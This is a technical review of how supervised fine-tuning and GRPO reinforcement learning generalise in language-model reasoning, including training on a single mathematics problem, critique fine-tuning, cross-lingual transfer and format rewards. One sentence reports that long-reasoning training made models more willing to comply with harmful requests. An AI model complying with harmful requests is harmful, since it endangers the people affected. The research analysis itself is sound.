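The two methods ended up fairly close in mathematics, which makes the comparison more informative than one at equal compute. The gains from SFT carried over to other reasoning tasks, though less than those from GRPO. The methods differ most in the last column, which includes instruction following and conversational question answering. Some of the SFT model's drop there must come from the form of its answers. On HaluEval, for instance, where the task is to judge whether an answer contains invented information, it scored 2.3%, far worse than guessing.

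Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100.$$

Plain scores are a better guide than the index, which is based on relative gains. A relative gain is the gain divided by the untrained model's score, so tests with low starting scores can dominate the result. A model trained with SFT on shorter answers had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the GRPO model, but the GRPO model had the higher average score. The SFT model had gained little in mathematics, and its score on one planning test had risen from 10.7 to 69.3.

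#### How long the training lasts

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model as Huan and colleagues and also took its training answers from Qwen3-32B, but found nearly the opposite for SFT. The researchers trained the model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they also found small gains or losses outside mathematics. After eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT had lowered the scores for programming and following instructions.

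Early in training, the answers became very long and often followed unproductive lines of reasoning. Later they became shorter and more accurate. Testing an early checkpoint can therefore make SFT look worse than it would after more training. This may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two groups also used different problems and settings.

Ren and colleagues trained one model for eight passes over 2,500 problems and another for one pass over 20,000, with the same batch size and number of training steps. The first scored 59.9% on the science test and the second 46.8%, so repetition doesn't always narrow what a model learns. However, 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores broadly. The SFT model in the programming benchmark went through its 64 answers about 900 times, far more than Ren and colleagues tried.

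They also trained models on reasoning about Countdown, a number puzzle. The Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Number puzzles contain no science, so the model must have learned something more general. Ren and colleagues suggest habits such as checking an answer and going back after a mistake. In this report's terms, that is probably a general gain, and it is little evidence of how far training on any one puzzle carries over. Weaker models gained much less from long reasoning and sometimes copied only its length. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

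#### Who wrote the answers

Hou and colleagues' SFT model came close to GRPO when it had as many answers to learn from. They then mixed answers from two sources, and the best mixture gave SFT a higher average than GRPO on tasks outside mathematics. However, 90% of the answers in that mixture came from the model already trained with GRPO, so, as in the card game, SFT did best when it could learn from the results of reinforcement learning.

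They attribute the benefit of more answers to rare solution methods. A language model identified 138 different methods in the training answers. Larger training sets included more of the rare ones, and models trained on those sets used rare methods more often in tests. This fits the idea that SFT carries over when its data show several ways to solve a problem, although the larger sets also gave the models more practice with everything else.

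### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

In the original experiment, "RL" always meant reinforcement learning after SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the SFT, every run on the text version of the card game failed, because the untrained model wrote long, rambling answers in which the checker couldn't find a solution to reward. Too much SFT was also a problem. Reinforcement learning couldn't restore a navigation model's ability to follow the new rule when the model started out getting fewer than 1% of steps right under that rule.

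The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the benefit of SFT before reinforcement learning as conditional. It cites work in which SFT made reinforcement learning less effective, and other work in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points than later ones.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the second stage adds. They generated synthetic reports of failed AI training runs, each with a broken configuration and excerpts from the logs. The model had to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size and correct the settings. A program gave partial credit for each piece. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 tasks with perfect answers, followed in one case by 60 steps of GRPO. The average scores, out of 1, were:

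| | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.309 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.325 |
| New tasks under shift | 0.340 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.370 |

SFT's gain carried over almost completely to the shifted tasks, which is hard to reconcile with memorisation. GRPO then added very little. Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg had chosen to compare the models on two of the harder task types. On those, GRPO added 0.22 percentage points without a shift (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points under shift (0.02 to 0.68). The second interval only just excludes zero, and it doesn't cover variation between training runs, only between tasks, because there was just one run.

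This is probably because SFT left few score differences for GRPO to learn from. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal scores, and on 95 of the 160 unshifted tasks where the SFT model still lost points, its three sampled answers all got the same score.

The setting favoured SFT because the demonstrations were flawless, the shift consisted of new wordings and variants of the same kinds of fault, and GRPO had a small budget of 960 task visits, at 16 tasks per step. A longer run, a larger model or poorer demonstrations could change the result considerably.

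### From one human language to another

Training in one language and testing in another resembles the change from Python to C++ in the programming benchmark, because the problem and its solution stay the same. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison of the two methods in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems in English or in translation, and tested it in up to ten languages.

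After training in English, GRPO outscored SFT on grade-school mathematics by 21 percentage points in English and by an average of 17 in the nine other languages. Huang and colleagues take the lead in the other languages as evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better across languages. But since GRPO also led in English, its lead elsewhere may simply mean that it had taught the model more mathematics.

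Their results on harder problems allow a fairer comparison, because the two methods were only three points apart in English. These are the scores after training in English, in percent:

| | English | French | German | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.1 | 27.2 | 16.3 | 36.6 | 17.4 | 38.9 |
| SFT | 59.7 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 18.1 | 33.6 |
| GRPO | 62.7 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |

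SFT did as well as GRPO in French and Spanish and better in German. In Japanese, SFT brought almost no improvement, and in Chinese it made the model worse. Reinforcement learning therefore carried over to more distant languages but had no advantage in the closer ones. The large gains in German and French suggest that the untrained model often failed for reasons other than mathematics, such as not giving its answer in the required format.

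Huang and colleagues suggest that the result in Japanese and Chinese is probably due in part to the GRPO model not always reasoning in the language of the question. A model that reasons in English about a Japanese question needs to understand Japanese but doesn't need to do mathematics in it. *AdaMame* (2026) reports a similar difference between the methods. SFT carried over poorly to languages outside the training data, while GRPO raised a small model's accuracy in those languages by a further 5.3 points.

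*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) tested GRPO alone on a much larger scale, with nine models and eleven training languages. Training on logic and mathematics puzzles in English raised scores on the same kinds of puzzle by 25.9 points in English and by more than 20 in most other languages. The gain in Swahili was 17.3 points, compared with 32.2 after training in Swahili.

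Dobler and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length, became much worse at difficult mathematics after reinforcement learning. Averaged over the training languages, its score fell by 15.7 points in the language of training and by 20.7 in other languages. The base version, without that earlier training, gained about 14 points in both cases. Training in English avoided most of the damage. Each experiment was run only once, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Still, losses this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning protects other abilities by default.

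### What survives of the slogan

"Memorises" is a fair description of SFT on bare answers with a fixed prompt. A model trained this way can fail to follow a new instruction or handle numbers that weren't in its training data. The description fits much less well when the answers include reasoning, the prompts vary, and the training is long enough but not extreme. Chu and colleagues were therefore probably wrong to blame SFT itself rather than its data. But the best SFT data often came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

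The evidence best supports the claim that reinforcement learning generalises if this means that it usually does less harm than SFT outside the training task. Even this depends on the starting model and the training data, as the losses in difficult mathematics show. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Without any SFT, the model may never produce an answer that earns a reward, and after very effective SFT, it may have little left to improve.

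Neither half of the slogan concerns a single example, because these studies train on large sets of problems and compare average scores.

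## Training on one mathematics problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained on a single mathematics problem did about as well on mathematics tests as the same model trained on 1,209 problems.

### A problem about a sail

The problem they study most closely concerns the pressure $P$ of the wind on a sail, which varies jointly as the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's speed $V$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The question is what wind speed produces 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The solution starts from $P = kAV^3$. The first case gives $4 = k \cdot 2 \cdot 512$, so $k = 1/256$, and the second then gives

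$$V^3 = \frac{32 \cdot 256}{4} = 2048, \qquad V \approx 12.7.$$

The answer in the dataset is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, could already do nearly everything the problem requires. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were "12.7" or "12.70" and only 6.3% were "12.8". If the checker accepted nothing but 12.8, the reward taught the model to prefer the less accurate answer. (Correcting the label made little difference to the test scores.)

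To find this problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems, a random sample from a collection of about 40,000. For each problem $i$ they recorded the share of correct attempts in every pass through the data, $s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E}$, and ranked the problems by the variance of these shares:

$$v_i = \operatorname{var}(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E}).$$

If the model always solves a problem, or never solves it, the variance of its success rate is zero. A success rate that goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 has a variance of 0.17. The sail problem had the highest variance. Finding it therefore took a training run on the whole set, and the paper acknowledges that training on a single problem doesn't save computing.

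Each training batch contains 128 copies of the problem, and the model makes eight attempts at each copy. GRPO compares the attempts within each group of eight. If 6.3% of attempts earn a reward at the start, a group has about a 40% chance of containing at least one success, so around 50 of the 128 groups give the model something to learn from in the first step. Over 2,000 steps the model makes about two million attempts at the same problem, compared with about 1,360 per seed in the programming benchmark.

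### How much the model improved

The best-known result comes from a different problem, which ranked thirteenth by variance. It gives three points on a circle and asks for the value of $m$ at which the line $mx + y - 1 = 0$ cuts the circle in a chord of length 4. The answer is 4/3, and the untrained model found it in 21.9% of its attempts. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in percent, on the 500 competition problems of MATH500 and on average over six mathematics tests:

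| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| The circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

A score of about 73% on 500 problems has a standard error of two percentage points, so the scores in the table don't justify ranking the four trained models.

Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the six tests. Picking the best of up to 100 checkpoints by test score tends to overstate a model's performance. The baseline is also uncertain, because their training software saved models at a higher numerical precision than the original download, and this alone raised the untrained model's average from 17.6 to 19.6. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gain of 17 or 18 points, but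 either could easily be larger than the 0.2-point gap between training on the circle problem and training on the full set.

#### Other models

They repeated the experiment with the sail problem on several other models, and once with PPO instead of GRPO. The table below shows the averages over the six tests. The last column, calculated here from the published averages, gives the gain from training on one problem as a share of the gain from training on 1,209.

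| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PPO | 17.6 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
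| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matched training on the full set only for the two mathematics models that had not yet had any further training. For the others, it produced roughly 60% of the full set's gain. The comparison puts single-problem training at a slight disadvantage, because the sail problem was chosen from a ranking based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and another problem might have suited the other models better. Training on sixteen problems nearly matched the full set, with an average of 21.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 47.9 for the DeepSeek model.

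The Llama model's average score rose by only 1.5 points, less than the effect of numerical precision on the Qwen model, though its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on two problems gave it an average of 21.0, higher than training on the full set, but with gains this small the ranking may well be due to chance. Training was also unstable, and in almost every Llama run the scores began to fall before step 200. The DeepSeek model got worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer with four or sixteen.

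The last row of the table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to answer questions, starting from the same base model. It scored 35.6 before training on the sail problem, almost exactly what the base model reached after training on the circle problem, and then gained very little. Training on one problem may have given the base model much of the improvement that Alibaba's own training had produced, which would explain why the Instruct model gained so little.

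### Progress after the problem is solved

The model was already solving its training problem in nearly every attempt before step 100, yet its test scores continued to rise. The average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. With the larger training set of 1,209 problems, by contrast, test scores had stopped improving noticeably by step 1,000, even though the model was still getting some of the training problems wrong after 2,000 steps.

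GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt succeeds, yet scores kept rising after the model had solved the training problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a term in their training loss that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The term makes the model vary its answers, and occasionally one of them is wrong. At an accuracy of 99.5%, about five of the 128 groups in a batch would contain a failure. These few mistakes strongly affect the update because GRPO gives more weight to the rarer outcome in a group. When the researchers left the term out, scores hardly rose after step 150.

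The researchers hypothesise that the sail problem continues to constrain the model after it has been solved. As the model tries new ways of writing solutions, the reward penalises any that make it fail on that problem, and those that remain may also be useful on others. The researchers have not tested this separately.

The late progress is easy to overestimate. With the sail problem, 14.0 of the 17.4 points came in the first 100 steps. The remaining 3.4 are probably an overestimate, because step 1,540 is the checkpoint with the best test average. With the circle problem, the average works out to only 25.8 at step 500, long after the model had learned to solve the problem, so some of the later gain may be a recovery from an earlier decline.

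*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined the same question with eight training problems instead of one, across several models and kinds of task. The models typically improved less after they had mastered the eight problems than before. Up to that point, training on eight problems often worked as well as training on 2,048. The main predictor of how well a model did on new problems was how long it took to master its training problems. A Llama model mastered eight mathematics problems within 100 steps and needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on others, which is consistent with its weak result from training on the sail problem.

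If a solved problem is useless for training only because the model no longer fails at it, a developer could supply the failures. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a method that constructs wrong attempts for problems the model always solves. In a preliminary experiment, accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 22% to 33% in 80 steps, and the model began to solve another 443 problems every time.

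#### Unreadable answers to the training problem

Very long training eventually made the model's solutions partly unintelligible. By step 500 the model wrote a short, conventional solution to the sail problem. By step 1,300 its solutions were longer and more varied in style. At step 1,860 it mixed the correct calculation with fragments of several languages, computer code and random symbols, but still ended with the expected answer. This overfitting began after about 1,400 steps with the sail problem and 1,800 with the circle problem, in both cases after well over a million attempts.

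The model's answers to test problems stayed readable, and at the same step 1,860 it scored 74% on MATH500. Asked for the roots of $(x-3)^3 + (x-7)^3 = (2x-10)^3$, it wrote an orderly solution using a theorem about rational roots that it had not used at step 1,300. The words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more frequent in its test answers late in training, whereas they became slightly less frequent with the larger training set.

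This could happen because the reward depends only on the final answer. Once the model reliably answers 12.8, the text before the answer can vary freely without lowering the reward, and the term that encourages variety favours such variation. SFT could not produce this result, because it penalises every departure from the reference text. A model can therefore have perfect recall of a problem while its written solutions look less and less like normal ones.

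### No clear advantage for the same topic

If training on one problem helped only with similar problems, training on a geometry problem should help most with geometry. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 14 problems and broke down the MATH500 scores by topic. The table below shows six of the rows and four of the seven topics. These scores come from the checkpoint with the best MATH500 result, so they differ slightly from those above.

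| Training problem | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Precalculus | All of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
| Sail (algebra) | 88.7 | 56.1 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Circle (geometry) | 89.5 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Common divisors (number theory) | 83.9 | 56.1 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 70.6 |
| Digit sums (number theory) | 83.9 | 53.7 | 58.1 | 46.4 | 64.4 |
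| Repeated derivatives (precalculus) | 86.3 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 |

Each column shows which training problem helped most with that topic. In number theory, the circle problem helped most of any single problem, and the number theory problem about digit sums helped least among those the model could solve. In geometry, the precalculus problem helped more than the circle problem.

By a rough calculation over the twelve problems that gave the model regular rewards, training on a problem raised the score on its own topic by an average of 1.4 points beyond its general effect. For each problem, this extra gain is the model's score on the topic minus the average score on that topic after training on problems from other topics. The same difference for MATH500 as a whole is then subtracted, because some problems are better training material in general. The topics contain only 38 to 124 test problems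 each, so the 1.4 points are too small to distinguish from zero. Each of the twelve problems raised the overall score by 28 to 38 points.

Even the worst of the twelve problems produced a gain of 28 points, so almost any problem the model can sometimes solve seems to give at least that much. The choice of problem adds up to ten points more, though not because of its topic. Models trained on the better problems also tended to peak much later. Those trained on the sail and circle problems peaked after more than 1,800 steps, while the model trained on one number theory problem peaked at step 20. Some problems may therefore be better partly because the model can train on them longer before deteriorating.

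The gains extended beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on the circle problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, training on the circle problem raised accuracy from 30.2% to 33.4%.

A gain that is about equally large for every topic gives no sign of a generalisation radius around the training problem. In this report's terms it is a general gain, which is easier to see with a single training problem than it was with the programming benchmark. But topic is a crude measure of distance. Counting the common divisors of two numbers has little in common with most other number theory problems, so nearly all of these tests are as far from the training problem as D4.

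The study did not test the model on anything closer to the sail problem, such as a translation of it, a version with the same numbers in another story, or a related problem in which the pressure grows with the square of the wind speed. Wang and colleagues wrote one variant, which asks only for the cube root of 2048, but they used it for training (it gave a lower average of 30.0) and never as a test. One-problem training may well have taught the model something specific about joint variation, on top of the general gain, but these tests could not have detected it.

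### Critiques of one problem

Ordinary SFT on a single problem doesn't produce the same improvement, but a variant of it does. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced this variant, in which the model learns to critique solutions instead of writing them. The prompt contains a problem and an attempted solution, and the model learns to reproduce a critique of the attempt, with the same loss as in SFT. In the test, the model gets only a problem and has to solve it.

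Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, applied this to the sail problem. Ten openly available models each wrote ten solutions, some right and some wrong. Seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic then critiqued every solution, producing 700 critiques. The researchers removed 43 that were incorrect or inconsistent and trimmed the rest to 600. For comparison, they trained models with ordinary SFT on 600 correct solutions to the sail problem, written by the same seven commercial models, and on a full dataset of about 40,900 problems.

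These are the average scores on the same six mathematics tests:

| Model | Untrained | SFT, one problem | SFT, full dataset | Critiques, one problem | Reinforcement learning, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 36.0 | – |

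Training on 600 critiques of attempts at one problem made all four models clearly better, and by more than SFT on the full dataset, while training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem made all four worse. The same commercial models wrote both sets, so neither the number of texts nor their source can explain the difference. Critiques require the model to respond to a different attempt each time, and the attempts contain many kinds of mistake. Correct solutions to the sail problem repeat more or less the same few lines of algebra.

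The variety of attempts explains only part of the improvement. When one model wrote all 100 attempts instead of ten models, the 7B model still averaged between 37.6 and 38.7, depending on which model wrote them. That is ten or eleven points above the untrained model, compared with fifteen points when the attempts came from all ten models.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less reliable. Wang, Nie and colleagues copied the reinforcement learning figures from the earlier paper, which had used a somewhat different test procedure, and for the smallest model they used the PPO result of 33.8 rather than the GRPO result of 35.0. On the 7B model, the two-point lead of critique fine-tuning comes entirely from one test, Minerva Math, where it scored 40.4% against 27.9% for reinforcement learning. They also quote an outside evaluation in which the untrained 7B model scored 32.2, which would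 reduce the gain from critiques from fifteen points to ten. However, they selected checkpoints on 500 separate problems, which is better practice than selecting on the tests.

Critique fine-tuning brought the 7B model above 75% on MATH500 in about five GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning on one problem took more than 120 to reach a similar score. The five hours cover only training, not generating 100 solutions and paying for critiques of them from several of the strongest models of the time.

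#### How far the critiques carried over

The choice of problem made a moderate difference. The 7B model averaged 38.7 after training on critiques of the circle problem, and 37.9 and 36.3 after training on critiques of two other problems. Training on all four problems together gave 40.1, which was lower than the sail problem alone. As with reinforcement learning, any one of the problems was enough to produce most of the gain.

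An experiment on three logic tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard gives a better view of distance, because the questions within each task are much more alike than those within a topic in mathematics. One task asks about causes, another about what a pronoun refers to, and the third about dates and durations. Wang, Nie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of one problem from each task in turn and tested it on all three:

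| Source of the problem | Causal Understanding | DisambiguationQA | Time Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Causal Understanding | 41.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| DisambiguationQA | 34.5 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| Time Arithmetic | 37.0 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

The pronoun questions improved most after training on a problem about time, which again looks like a general gain. But the time questions also improved most after training on a time problem, and did not improve after training on the pronoun problem. With 200 questions, the difference between 14.0% and 2.5% is much too large to be chance. This is one of the few signs in the single-problem experiments that training on a problem helps more with questions of the same kind than with others.

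#### Whether 600 critiques are one example

The training set contains only one problem, the sail problem. Without it, none of the 600 critiques would exist, so the whole effect is attributable to that problem in the sense of $\Delta(i \to j)$. The training data includes no other test-like problem, so the effect cannot come from the model practising a wide range of mathematics.

The critique fine-tuning set for one problem contains 600 texts, with about 370,000 tokens of critique. These texts also add outside knowledge, because seven strong models explained what was right and wrong in a hundred different attempted solutions. The student could therefore pick up habits of checking and explaining that have nothing to do with sails. Reinforcement learning uses far more text, but the model writes all of it, and the only outside information is the problem and its answer. Calling both methods "learning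 from one example" hides this difference. Critique fine-tuning is more accurately described as distilling the behaviour of strong models through their critiques of solutions to a single problem.

The critiques don't have to be right about the problem. In the sample that Wang, Nie and colleagues print, the attempt gives the cube root of 2048 as 12, and the critique approves it after claiming that $12^3 \times 4 / 256$ equals 32, when it equals 27. One sample is little evidence of how common such errors were, but a critique like this can hardly have taught the model to solve the sail problem. Whatever was useful in it must have been more general, such as the routine of going through a solution step by step.

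Wang, Nie and colleagues report that the method gave mixed results on models that had already learned to reason well, a limit similar to the one in reinforcement learning.

### One problem and many subjects

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tested whether training a model on one mathematics problem also improves it in physics, biology and other subjects. They trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 140 steps, using one problem at a time from each of seven topics in the MATH dataset. The algebra problem, for example, starts with a polygon with 100 vertices whose $x$-coordinates add up to 2009. The midpoints of its sides form a second polygon, and the midpoints of the second polygon's sides form a third. The task is to find the sum of the third polygon's $x$-coordinates, which is still 2009 because taking midpoints doesn't change the sum.

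They also had strong models invent problems that combine several sciences, and chose the one that seemed to require the most mathematical skills. It asks how many photons of a given wavelength are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The label is 2, which is slightly wrong, like the sail problem's label. Breaking the fragment's 30 hydrogen bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole, and two photons supply only about 598.5, so the correct answer is 3.

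These are some of the results, in percent:

| Training data | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Computer science | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| About 8,000 MATH problems | 37.2 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| 1,389 selected MATH problems | 38.0 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 35.1 | 25.0 |
| One geometry problem | 15.5 | 9.9 | 55.1 | 37.1 | 23.8 |
| One prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 29.2 |
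| The DNA problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 30.8 |

Training on any one of the seven natural problems gave a higher overall average than the full MATH training set did, and six of the seven also beat the selected set. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between single problems to the range of skills each requires. This is hard to establish with so few problems, whose averages are mostly within a few points of one another.

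Placing a worked natural problem in the prompt, without any training, raised the average to between 13.2 and 19.4, depending on the problem. The largest of these gains was more than half the largest gain from training on a natural problem. How much an example helps in the prompt is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps in training, since the DNA problem, the most effective one for training, helped least in the prompt, with an average of only 7.7.

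Li and colleagues also ranked the subjects by how closely the wording of their questions resembles that of mathematics problems. Training on the best single problem for each subject beat training on the MATH set by 7.7 points in the half of subjects closest to mathematics and by 14.5 points in the more distant half. Li and colleagues conclude that training on one problem generalises better to distant subjects. However, the comparison favours the single problems because it compares the best of seven models in each subject with one model trained on MATH. One of the main tests has only 100 questions per subject, so picking the best of seven could add several points by chance.

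Even so, an advantage that grows with distance is the reverse of a generalisation radius. In the most extreme case, training on the geometry problem lowered the model's mathematics score by five points and raised its biology score by fifty. A geometry problem can't have taught the model biology, and the untrained model's score of 5.1% was below the 10% expected from guessing on a test with ten options per question. The model must have already known many of the answers but failed to give them in a way that earned credit.

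## What the gain from one problem consists of

A single problem about wind on a sail can hardly contain enough mathematics to double a model's score on competition tests. Wang and colleagues think the model could already reason well before this training and that one problem was enough to bring this out. This could mean that the model learned to finish its answers and write them in the format the grader requires, that it learned to rely more on methods it already used some of the time, or that it recalled test problems from its earlier training.

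### Answers the grader can read

The prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box, a LaTeX command that the grading program looks for. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did this in only 60% of its MATH500 answers. To find out how much of the gain comes from form, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a format reward, which gave 1 to any answer the grader could read, right or wrong. These are the scores in percent:

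| Training problems | What earned a reward | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1,209 problems | The correct answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |
| 1,209 problems | Any readable answer | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| The sail problem | The correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| The sail problem | Any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |

The format reward produced most of the gain without telling the model which answers were right. In the version of the paper presented at the conference NeurIPS, Wang and colleagues attribute 8.6 points of the MATH500 gain and 7.0 points of the average gain to something beyond format. These figures match the scores after training on the circle problem minus the scores with a format reward on all 1,209 problems:

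$$73.6 - 65.0 = 8.6, \qquad 35.7 - 28.7 = 7.0.$$

The circle problem's total gains were 37.6 and 18.1 points, so about 29 and 11 points, or 77% and 61% of the total, are format gain. Comparing two different training sets makes little difference here, since the remainders are 7.4 and 5.8 points with the sail problem on both sides.

This also explains why so many different problems worked. Each of the twelve usable problems in the previous section raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points, and the format reward raised it by 29. The weakest problems may have taught the model little beyond how to give readable answers.

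"Format" is a slightly misleading name for this gain, because the untrained model rarely wrote the right answer outside the box. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere. It gave the untrained model 35.8% on MATH500, almost the same as the 36.0% from the grading program, which counts only boxed answers. Late in training, the two scores were 74.6% and 74.0%. More often, the untrained model seems not to have reached an answer at all, since up to 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for a Llama model. A format reward discourages this because a response that never reaches an answer gets no reward.

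The same check provides some evidence of a gain beyond format. Between steps 60 and 1,860, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer fell from 97% to 94%, but the score rose from 69.8% to 74.0%, so more boxed answers can't explain the rise. However, the rise is small for a test with 500 problems, and step 1,860 was the best checkpoint on this test.

On multiple-choice tests, whether the answer is in a box can matter much more. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored stored responses from models before and after reinforcement learning, using a program that reads a stated answer inside or outside a box. For four pairs of 7B models, the average gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. On MATH500 and GSM8K, programs that read only the box already gave nearly the right gain. These models had trained on many problems, and a 32B pair showed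 almost no such effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training on Li and colleagues' geometry problem improved a model's ability in biology by fifty points.

### Labels and loss terms

The reward is only one of the terms in Wang and colleagues' training loss. The others are the KL penalty, weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights, and the term that keeps the model's answers varied by rewarding higher entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

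$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if one has 0.99.

Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with different combinations of these terms and with different labels, meaning the answer that earns a reward. The scores come from the best checkpoint on each test, so they are slightly higher than those above:

| Terms in the loss | Label | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
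|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 12.8 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy | not used | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Reward | 12.8 | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| All | 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| All | 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| All | 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| All | 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |

Training with no terms in the loss can't change the model, yet the model scored 39.8 afterward instead of 36.0. The difference probably comes from the higher numerical precision of the saved models, so a few points in any of these comparisons may not come from learning.

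The reward term alone gave 71.8, while weight decay and the KL penalty did nothing without it. That makes "grokking" an unlikely explanation. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later, and the effect depends heavily on weight decay or similar terms.

The entropy term alone raised the score to 63.4 after 20 steps, even though it doesn't use the label. Training for longer made the model's output random, and its accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain comes from better formatting, since it is about as large as the gain from the format reward. A little more randomness might, for example, help the model stop repeating itself, but they leave this for later work.

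The model could not guess 929725, so no attempt earned a reward and only the other terms had any effect. It scored 64.4, close to the 65.4 it reached when Wang and colleagues removed only the reward term. The usual label of 12.8 added 9.4 points to that 65.4. This is another estimate of what the correct answer contributes, close to the 7.4 and 8.6 points from the format comparison.

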